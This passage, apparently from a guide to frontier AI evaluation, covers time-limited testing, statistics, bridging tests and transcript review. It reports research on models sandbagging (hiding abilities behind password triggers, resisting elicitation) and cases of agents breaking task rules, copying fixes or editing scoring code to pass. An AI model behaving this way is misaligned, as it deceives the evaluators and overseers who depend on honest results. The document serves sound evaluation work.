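| Reading transcripts | Refusals look like inability, and cheating looks like success | Too low or too high |
| Analysis | Scores from different setups end up in one comparison | Wrong ranking |
| Review | Mistakes from the earlier stages reach readers | Any of these |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models started Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network, with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that weren't interrupted. AISI found the error and described the result as an attack by someone already inside the network. If AISI had missed the error, readers would have credited the models with gaining that access themselves.

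A smaller mistake affected SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the model's World-Class Bio score from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October because the model had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not. There is no evidence that haste caused either mistake, but evaluators with less time are less likely to catch such mistakes.

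The British government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* asks evaluators to write automatic checks for their tools and scoring code, to catch faults that lower scores. They must also run the test on a frontier model and read the logs by hand, looking for connection errors and broken tools. If a fault makes a random tenth of attempts fail, a model that would have scored 60% scores 54%.

Faults often do more damage on long tasks. Suppose a connection has a 2% chance of failing in any hour, and a failure ends the attempt. The fault will end 2% of one-hour attempts and 33% of 20-hour attempts. An evaluator who doesn't fix it will underestimate the model most on long tasks, which matter most for its time horizon.

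A short window probably weakens elicitation more than any other stage of an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold for the task or rerun tests that failed. They have to rely on public benchmarks and existing prompts, which tend to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities.

In a short evaluation, evaluators may not have time to read every transcript. SecureBio's runs of the nine ABLE tasks on GPT-5.5 produced at least 180 transcripts. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 45 hours to read them, which is more than the about 32 working hours in four business days. Evaluators can read a sample or have a language model flag suspicious attempts, but both methods will miss some.

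Evaluators who look only at scores can be badly misled. Going by GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in METR's tests, they would have put its time horizon at over 270 hours, without knowing that some of its successes came from breaking the rules.

Developers sometimes replace the model during testing. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. If a checkpoint arrives on the third day of a five-day window, evaluators have at most three days to test it, and they have to decide which earlier results still apply.

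### How much error comes from chance

If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of *n* tasks randomly sampled from the work the evaluator cares about, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

When something never happens in *n* attempts, the margin-of-error formula gives zero, which is wrong. Evaluators can instead calculate the highest true rate, *p*, at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* attempts. That chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

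| Number of tasks or attempts | Margin at a 50% success rate | Highest plausible rate of something that never happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 14% |
| 50 | 14 points | 6% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3% |
| 500 | 4 points | 0.6% |

A model that never fails in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The same arithmetic applies when a model never succeeds at something dangerous. If its true success rate is 3%, someone who tries another 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

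A small number of runs also leaves the success rate uncertain, even when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on one simulated network, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, even on that network.

Comparing two models takes more data than scoring one. If two models each score about 50% on separate sets of 50 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this margin, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks then affects both scores.

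Evaluators short of time may run the same tasks repeatedly because this is easier than writing new ones. Repeated runs improve precision less than the same number of runs on new tasks. Suppose a model always solves a third of the possible tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. One attempt at each of 50 tasks gives a margin of error of about 14 points. Ten attempts at each reduce it only to about 12, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. One attempt at each of 500 tasks takes the same number of runs and reduces the margin to about 4 points.

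### Why more tasks don't repair poor elicitation

The margin of error describes how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew different tasks but used the same setup, not how the model would do with a better setup.

Suppose a model can solve 50% of tasks, but a poor prompt reduces this to 40%. A test with 50 tasks would give an average score of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54%, which includes the model's true ability of 50%. With 500 tasks, the interval would be about 36% to 44%, which excludes it. The larger test is more precise, but it gives readers more confidence in a score that is too low.

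The typical error is √(*bias*² + *sampling error*²), where the bias is the ten points lost to the prompt. Going from 50 tasks to 500 reduces the typical error only from 12.2 points to 10.2, while fixing the prompt and keeping the 50 tasks reduces it to 7.1. In this example, evaluators should work on the prompt first and add tasks only once they have some reason to think the setup is adequate.

A company can make an evaluation harder by limiting how many requests evaluators may send. They then have to use some of these requests to try out prompts, which leaves fewer attempts for the final score.

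### How good is the developers' reply?

OpenAI argued in response to the Financial Times report that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were almost identical to the models it released.

Automation can partly make up for a lack of time or staff. Software can start thousands of attempts at once and score many of them without human help. Quick tests can also be informative, since Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 short attempts. Designing the tests is harder to automate. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Automation therefore saves the most time when evaluators already have a good test, and the least when a model has a new ability that nobody has written a test for.

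The claim about checkpoints is easy to check by running the same test on both versions, and a general assurance is no substitute for doing so. GPT-5.5's two different scores on World-Class Bio may reflect a change between versions.

Developers also expect outside evaluators to do only part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the purposes of outside assessments are to confirm a company's findings, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Confirming a result might take a few days if the company shares its tests and transcripts, but a specialist looking for something the company missed needs much longer.

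A company can also give outside evaluators much less time than it gives itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections, yet SecureBio still had only four business days.

Charnock and colleagues base their argument for longer windows on what the work requires, which doesn't show how much the other 16 days would have added. An experiment could measure this by comparing what similar teams find when given the same model for 5, 10 or 20 business days. Indirect evidence comes from elicitation studies, such as the one in which a better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. That result shows how much extra work on a scaffold can add, but not how many days the work takes.

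When a search for a dangerous ability finds nothing, a longer search gives stronger evidence that the ability is absent. Suppose a model has such an ability and testers have a 5% chance of discovering it on each working day. They would find it 19% of the time in four days and 64% of the time in twenty. If false alarms are rare, finding nothing in four days reduces the odds that the ability exists to 81% of what they were before, and finding nothing in twenty days reduces them to 36%. The 5% figure is invented, and the real chance is probably lower at first, while testers learn how the model works, which would make four days of finding nothing even weaker evidence.

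### Why evaluators accept short windows

Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free.

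AEF-1 reveals some of these pressures but can't remove them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard offers no solution to an evaluator's worry about losing future access after an unfavourable report. The same worry could discourage an evaluator from refusing a four-day window. Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard's question about employment, which asks only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor. In METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

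### Deeper access

More access can make up for some of the missing time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model and read its answers, with little information about it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind its answers and some internal signals, and train it further on their own data | Large improvements in ability |
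| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings, with comprehensive information about it | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs can greatly reduce the sampling needed. An evaluator who can only read the model's answers needs about 1,500 of them to establish that it gives a certain answer 1% of the time, to within half a percentage point. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the figure directly if the answer has a fixed wording. This doesn't work for a long hacking task, where the model could succeed in countless ways.

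Further training can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't, including those that refusals hide. But preparing the data and checking the results takes time, so four days of AL2 access may reveal little more than AL1 access.

The main drawback of giving evaluators more access is the security risk. An evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and if successful ways around its safeguards leaked, they would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, and supervised work on company premises. These precautions take staff time, and companies may lack people with the right experience.

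### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company could write tests while the model is still training and run them again on the final version, so they wouldn't have to fit every stage into the last week. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI followed in November with partners including Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

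The conditions evaluators work under matter as much as the extra time. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their highly privileged employees. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, protection from retaliation, and public findings with only limited redactions.

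Another of its conditions is that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, which seems to break that condition. Goodfire's position is less clear. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so if it still holds that stake, a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's evaluators. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this but wouldn't prohibit it.

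### Minimum waiting periods

Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A rule could also require a company to wait a fixed time between giving evaluators a model and releasing it. The main difficulty is deciding when that period starts. If it starts with an early checkpoint, the company can keep training and release a different model. Starting it with the launch candidate lets evaluators test the model the company plans to release, but the company then has to hold back a finished product.

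Over twenty business days, or about four weeks, the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete grows by about 19% at the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimate for 2026. A company that waits alone falls that far behind its competitors, but a rule requiring every company to wait would leave their ranking largely unchanged. Companies would also have to supervise outside access for longer.

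Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a lot during a 20-day evaluation. Evaluators could develop and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then repeat the important ones on the final version. They would still need a few days at the end with a model the company had stopped changing.

### Pooled funding

More time helps little if an evaluator can't pay staff or buy computing power. The EU code asks companies to provide enough staff and computing power, including enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does others without their funding.

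Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on the company whose model it was testing, and could afford to keep staff between releases. Charitable funding has filled some of the gap, but it is unpredictable and can bring its own conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman, for example, objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

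The money in a common fund would still come from the industry, so the people who allocate it would need to be independent too. A fund also can't make a company give evaluators a model earlier.

### Choosing which tests to run

Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to choose their tests better. AISI reports that France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises them to work out first which results matter to the decision when time, computing, access and expertise are limited. Members of the international network of AI institutes also consider setting priorities essential, according to AISI, but they left open which measurements should come first.

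Suppose an evaluator has four days and three tests to choose from. A knowledge test takes one day and has a 2% chance of changing the decision to release the model. A safeguards test takes two days and has a 10% chance, and a set of agent tasks takes three days and has a 30% chance. Running the two quickest tests first gives a 12% chance of changing the decision and leaves too little time for the agent tasks. Running the agent tasks and then the knowledge test raises the chance to 31%.

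SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that evaluators can face this kind of choice in practice. Another high score on a knowledge test would probably have changed little, but more work on the agent tasks, whose results SecureBio described as less conclusive, could have given decision-makers new information.

The ranking depends on what evaluators already expect, so they will tend to drop tests in areas where earlier models were weak, even though a new model may have improved there. A quick check in each of those areas would reduce this risk, but it would take time away from the highest-ranked tests.

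## How can an evaluator check that a result carries over?

In this invented example, a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that checks prescriptions for dangerous mistakes. In a published study, an AI system spotted the mistake in only 60 of 100 prescriptions. But the study tested an older model with no tools, while the assistant uses a newer model that can search a drug database. The hospital's evaluator can take six steps to find out how far the 60% result applies to the assistant.

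### 1. Describe the target system

The evaluator starts by writing down the conclusion the hospital wants to draw, then lists every difference between the two systems.

| | Tested system | Target system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A company's small model from 2025 | Its largest model from 2026 |
| Reasoning | Off | On |
| Tools | None | Drug-database search and calculator |
| Safeguards | Not reported | Refuses some questions about overdoses |
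| Prescriptions | Typed summaries, each with one mistake | Full records, nearly all correct |

This check takes a few hours and reveals mismatches that don't show in the average score. It works badly when a study doesn't report its settings, and most studies don't. The evaluator should treat an unreported setting as a possible difference.

The list is also wrong if the service isn't running the model it advertises. In addition to the statistical tests of model identity, evaluators can do a quick check described in July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run a handful of tasks, compare the results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

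A list of differences can't show how much each one matters, or even whether it raises or lowers the result. The next steps show that the drug database does harm, although it looks like an advantage for the assistant.

### 2. Run a bridging test

A bridging test runs the same sample of tasks on the system originally evaluated and on the current one, then compares the results task by task. The evaluator gets the study's 100 prescriptions, half with a wrong dose and half with two drugs that interact badly.

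| | Wrong dose | Drug interaction | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems found the mistake | 22 | 23 | 45 |
| Only the old system found it | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Only the assistant found it | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Neither found it | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Old system's score | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| Assistant's score | 70% | 50% | 60% |

The assistant and the system in the study differ on 30 prescriptions. The assistant is 22 points better at finding wrong doses and 22 points worse at finding interactions, so the study is a poor guide to either. An evaluator who compared only the averages would miss these differences and conclude that the study's result carries over perfectly.

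Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the new system solves, *c* the number that only the old one solves, and *n* the total number of tasks. The estimated shift is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Across all 100 prescriptions, the shift is zero, with a margin of 11 points. For each kind of mistake, the shift is 22 points in size, with a margin of 14.

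Even the equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the systems perform equally well overall. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a shift would change the hospital's decision, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit is five points and the systems continue to disagree on 30% of tasks, the check requires about 460 tasks.

Some disagreement is due to chance. Liu and Han found that repeated runs of an unchanged system typically differed on 13% of hard programming tasks. If the old system's results vary that much between runs, chance could account for 13 of the 30 differences, but it would be unlikely to put nearly all the gains in one category and nearly all the losses in the other. The evaluator has to choose the categories before seeing the results, because some way of dividing 100 tasks will always look uneven.

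Similar averages hide differences in real data too. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tested on 189 tasks whether clarifying questions help models. In one setup, pairing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 5, the questions turned 19 failures into successes and 18 successes into failures. The average success rate barely changed, although a fifth of the outcomes did, some of them probably by chance.

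The evaluator can use the shift to adjust the study's other results on similar tasks. If the old system found 70% of interactions in a larger set, the best guess for the assistant is 48%, with a margin of at least 14 points. The adjustment doesn't apply to other kinds of task, and it is unreliable near 0% and 100% because scores can't go past those limits.

Running 100 short tasks on both systems costs little, but the old system may be unavailable if the company has withdrawn it. In that case, the evaluator can run only the new system and compare its results with the study's results for each task, if the researchers published them. The test can also mislead if the tasks have been public long enough to appear in the newer model's training data. Testing the newer model on a few newly written prescriptions would help to reveal this.

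### 3. Change one part at a time

A bridging test measures the difference between two systems without explaining it. To find the cause, the evaluator changes one part of the configuration and keeps everything else fixed. These are the scores on the 50 drug interactions:

| | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 72% | 66% |
| New model | 80% | 50% |

Without tools, the newer model does at least as well as the old one, but its score drops by 30 points when it gets them, so the change of model doesn't explain the drop. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

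Changing only the model adds 8 points to the study's result, and changing only the tools subtracts 6. Adding both effects to the study's result predicts a score of 74% for the assistant, but it scores 50%. Testing one change at a time can't show whether two parts work badly together, so the evaluator also has to test some combinations. Six parts with two settings each would give 64 combinations, too many for most budgets. An approach that needs fewer tests is to start from the target system, switch each part back to the study's version one at a time, and then test combinations of the parts that affected the score.

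#### Separating effort from ability

The researchers who tested the old model may have spent weeks improving its prompt. If the evaluator gives that prompt unchanged to the new model, the comparison partly measures how much work went into prompting each model. Giving both models the same number of prompt revisions makes the comparison fairer.

Tuning and scoring on separate tasks matters here too. The network recommends starting with two to five exploratory tasks, which evaluators study by hand. With only 100 prescriptions, its suggested split would leave 20 to 30 for the final score, giving a margin of error of about 20 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and the hospital's evaluator would do better to tune on fewer prescriptions or write more of them.

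Benchmark data can leak into an agent's prompt even in official code. The official code for TAU-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service, includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some of those examples came from the benchmark itself. Its team noticed this only after running the agent, and then dropped the agent from the analysis.

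AISI's elicitation protocol makes its experiments somewhat more disciplined. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix glaring failures before drawing conclusions, and they report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't. AISI reports the failures partly to avoid duplicated effort, but they also help outsiders judge how hard the evaluators tried.

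How hard an evaluator should try to get the best performance from a system depends on who will use it. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. An evaluator worried about skilled attackers should use every technique available. The hospital's pharmacists will use the assistant as supplied, so a prompt that only a specialist could write would make the test less representative.

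### 4. Test the elicitation on a hidden ability

When elicitation fails to improve a score, the model may lack the ability or the method may be poor. Researchers can test the method on a model they have trained to hide a known ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples.

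On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond those of human experts, because there may be no one who can write a good demonstration.

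In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover by combining the password with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that on code generation, the resulting model resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

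#### A blind test of the evaluators

In those experiments, the researchers knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) without knowing which models did it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a trigger. For one of them, the trigger was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

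The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. Prompts often improved the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and ended with two classified correctly.

Fine-tuning recovered hidden ability much better than it detected deception. Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, though the team ran out of time to try it on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. But fine-tuning also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points. It raised one sandbagging model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, while the trigger for that model's hidden ability raised it by only 13. A rise after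 fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding that much ability. This may not matter to an evaluator who wants to know what someone could get the model to do.

Other kinds of fine-tuning worked less well. Training the models not to refuse did not recover any of the lost performance, and training on a different task failed when a model underperformed on only one kind of task.

#### A model built to resist

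Finke and colleagues wanted a harder test for elicitation methods, so they trained a model to withhold security flaws that a weaker overseer would miss. The table shows how many of these flaws three versions of the same model reported after each kind of elicitation.

| Elicitation method | Ordinary model | Password-locked model | Model trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
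| One worked example | 81% | 14% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questions from a weaker model | 76% | 39% | 0% |
| Training on a weaker model's unrelated chats | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Training on a weaker model's answers to the task | 24% | 61% | 8% |

An evaluator who tried all five methods on the resistant model would have estimated its ability at 8% or less. Finke and colleagues read the model's private reasoning and verified that it still found the flaws, identifying them there about as often as the ordinary model did. Much more training on unrelated chats raised its score to 40%, but further training made its output incoherent.

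The ordinary model has no hidden ability, yet training it on a weaker model's material cut its score from 71% to as little as 24%. An evaluator who reported only the score after training would have badly underestimated what the model can do. Fine-tuning is the strongest method in these studies when the demonstrations are good, but it can lower scores when they are poor, so evaluators should keep the best score from any method.

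#### What these models can show

An evaluator can expose a weak method by testing it on an artificial model that is known to have a particular ability. If the method misses that ability, its failure to find one in a real model means little. A success is harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that learned to underperform in some other way. Resistant models may instead be harder to unlock, since Finke and colleagues trained theirs against several of the methods they later tested.

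Most real underperformance probably has more ordinary causes, such as a bad prompt or a missing tool. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning can't show what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, so this check doesn't replace the previous one. This check also requires fine-tuning access and people to build the hidden ability, so it suits an institute that tests for dangerous abilities but not a hospital choosing a product.

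### 5. Read the transcripts

A transcript records what the model received, what it did and what came back. The hospital's evaluator reads the transcripts for the 25 drug interactions that the assistant missed.

| What happened | Cases | Does it count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The database login had expired, and the assistant took the empty result to mean there was no interaction | 15 | Only if the hospital's own copy would have the same fault |
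| The assistant refused to discuss an overdose | 2 | Yes for this product, but not as evidence of what the model knows |
| The answer was right, but the scoring program didn't recognise a brand name | 1 | No |
| The assistant had the information it needed and missed the interaction | 7 | Yes |

Tools hurt the new model so much because it relied on the empty search result, which the old model mostly ignored. The evaluator shouldn't count those 15 cases as successes, because the assistant might have missed some of them anyway. After the evaluator repairs the login and the scoring and repeats the test, the assistant finds 41 of the 50 interactions, or 82%.

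Published tests contain the same kinds of fault. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect examples, including tool errors that accounted for more than half of failed tasks and a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. They also examined the airline tasks in TAU-bench and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed in five out of five attempts.

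Transcripts can also show that a success was unearned. Kirgis and colleagues describe coding agents that copied the fix from a project's later history or edited the scoring code. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how bad a failure was. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than twice the correct amount, which would worry a company more than a polite refusal.

#### How many to read

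Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate how many transcripts an evaluator must read to rule out a common fault. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts and a reader notices it with probability *s*, the chance of not finding it in *n* transcripts is (1 − 0.05*s*)^*n*. To bring that chance down to 5%, a person who notices 80% of faults needs about 75 transcripts, and a program that notices half of them needs about 120.

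The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent, but a broken tool tends to spoil every attempt at the same task. An evaluator therefore learns more from reading one transcript from each of 75 tasks than from reading 75 attempts at five tasks.

Mohl and colleagues built programs that use a language model to look for four faults in benchmarks: access to the answers, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. The programs found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading a random sample would probably have missed. The programs' accuracy varied a lot across benchmarks and types of fault. The people who checked the final results could see what the programs had flagged, so they may have missed some of the same problems.

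Refusals can also be easy to miss. Mohl and colleagues cite an AISI review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model used the tool for submitting answers to refuse about 30% of its tasks. A scoring program would have recorded those refusals as wrong answers.

Transcripts are much better at revealing broken tools than hidden ability. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, one sandbagging model imitated a weaker model so well that the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. An automated reader wrongly flagged another model as sandbagging, partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50%. Seeing the private reasoning of the resistant model that Finke and colleagues built would have helped, but companies often withhold such reasoning, and it may not include everything that affects a model's answer.

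### 6. Compare the test with real use

The assistant now scores 70% on wrong doses and 82% on interactions. These scores are useful to the hospital only if its own mistakes are like those in the study. The hospital checks its records and finds that 40% of past mistakes were wrong doses, 10% were interactions, and 50% were drugs that the patient's notes gave a reason to avoid, such as an allergy. Weighting the two scores by how often those mistakes occur gives an average of 72% for the half of mistakes that the test covers, but the hospital has no evidence about the other half.

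The study also used only prescriptions that contained a mistake, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose one prescription in 100 is wrong, and the assistant finds 72% of mistakes of every kind but wrongly flags 5% of correct prescriptions. In 10,000 prescriptions it would raise 72 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so pharmacists might soon start ignoring it.

The hospital can measure this by running the assistant in the background for a few months while pharmacists work as usual. That costs far more than the other checks and requires access to private records. The estimate of missed mistakes would still be too low if the assistant and the pharmacists tend to overlook the same mistakes, because nobody would know about them.

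Tests and real work often have different standards of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and colleagues in which software project maintainers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. Maintainers reject some human work too, so the fairest comparison would have them judge human and AI solutions without knowing which was which.

Company records, such as OpenAI's data on its research agents, cover real work but are biased, because employees presumably choose which tasks to give the agents. If employees mostly delegate tasks they expect AI to do well, the recorded success rate will be higher than it would be on the rest of their work. If they delegate harder tasks as models improve, the success rate can stay flat. Evaluators can reduce both problems by sampling tasks at random from all the work employees do, including the tasks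 they kept for themselves.

### What a report should contain

Most readers can't run these checks, so they depend on what evaluators report. Three recent documents set out what those reports should include.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test a named model on a practical task. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and a "capability frame" that fits the model. For example, a paper on a company's small model can make claims about that product but not about frontier models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the core items would add about two sentences to most papers, and they want journals to reject papers that omit these items.

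After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. The criteria, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cover only chemical and biological benchmarks so far, though the authors think most of them would suit other fields. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, they suggest that the company show it to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report.

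The network's guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It doesn't cover tests of AI agents or how to interpret results.

| Information | VERSIO-AI | STREAM | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Core item | Yes | Yes |
| Date of the test | Yes | No separate criterion | In the logs |
| Active safeguards | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Results with other settings | No separate item | Yes | Yes, including rejected settings |
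| Number of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Margin of error | No separate item | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | No separate item | Yes | Not covered |

Surprisingly, VERSIO-AI's core items leave out the date, even though products often change under the same name. A separate specification for the checklist treats a missing date as grounds for rejection, but it omits the core items on reasoning and capability frame. Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two versions.

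The study that the hospital read might have had this abstract:

> We tested whether AI can check prescriptions. ChatGPT found the mistake in 60% of cases. AI is not yet safe for use in pharmacies.

A version that follows the main items would be longer:

> We tested Model 4 Mini (version 2025-11-03), a company's small model, through its API from 2 to 6 February 2026. Reasoning was off, the model had no tools, and the standard safeguards were on. We tuned the prompt on 30 separate prescriptions. In one run on 100 new prescriptions, each containing one mistake, the model found 60 of the mistakes (95% interval 50% to 70%). It refused two, which we counted as failures. Hospital pharmacists found 78. This setup misses too many mistakes to replace a pharmacist's check. We did not test the company's larger model, reasoning or a drug database, and we did not measure false alarms.

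The result is the same, but the hospital could now fill in nearly all of the first column in its list of differences. It could also see that the last sentence of the original abstract applied to a product it wasn't planning to buy.

An evaluation can be reported clearly and still be poorly run. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers how clearly a company describes its tests, not how well it ran them. A paper that accurately describes a poor prompt could likewise satisfy every VERSIO-AI item.

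If an old model is no longer available, later evaluators need its results on each task to run a bridging test, but none of VERSIO-AI's 13 items or STREAM's 28 criteria calls for reporting them. The network does tell evaluators to keep their full logs. If evaluators also shared the task-by-task results from those logs, where it is safe to do so, others could compare a new system with one they can no longer run.

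## How long does an evaluation stay valid, and when must it be repeated?

Suppose a company tested a model in the spring and wants to release an updated version in the summer. It can rely on the spring result, rely on it only if the score was far enough below the level that would cause concern, or test again. A regulator deciding whether to accept the spring result has the same options.

Testing again gives the best evidence, but evaluators can't keep up with every release. In May 2026, METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

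### A conclusion with a six-month limit

In November 2025, METR published a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, that also covered the systems OpenAI might develop over the next six months. METR considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain and keep the resources it needs to run without human help. It concluded that both were unlikely in that period unless progress departed sharply from the trend.

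The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated how high OpenAI's horizon might go:

1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing.
2. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
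3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

This gave a ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give a ceiling below 20 hours.

METR called the extrapolation aggressive, but faster progress could have removed most of the margin. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later estimated, a company's two-month head start plus six more months of progress would raise the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 12.6 hours.

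Changing the scoring rules raised the upper limit more than six months of projected growth did. METR had counted rule-breaking runs as failures and kept seven tasks it considered faulty. When it counted those runs as successes and removed the seven tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. That limit, for the model OpenAI already had, was above the ceiling projected for April.

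METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. Making researchers ten times as fast would require almost full automation, because people would still have to check the AI's code. If checking takes 15% of the time that writing the code would have taken, the speedup can't exceed about 6.7 times (1/0.15), however fast the AI works.

METR also expected agents to be less useful in practice than on benchmarks, partly because older AI tools had slowed programmers down in its early-2025 trial.

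The conclusion also depended on statements from OpenAI that METR summarized publicly but didn't verify. OpenAI said it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities in the model or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. If OpenAI had held back a much better scaffold, both the measured horizon and the ceiling would have been too low.

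Part of the evaluation went out of date before METR finished it. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

### Did the ceiling hold?

| Model | Date in 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | 6.5 hours |
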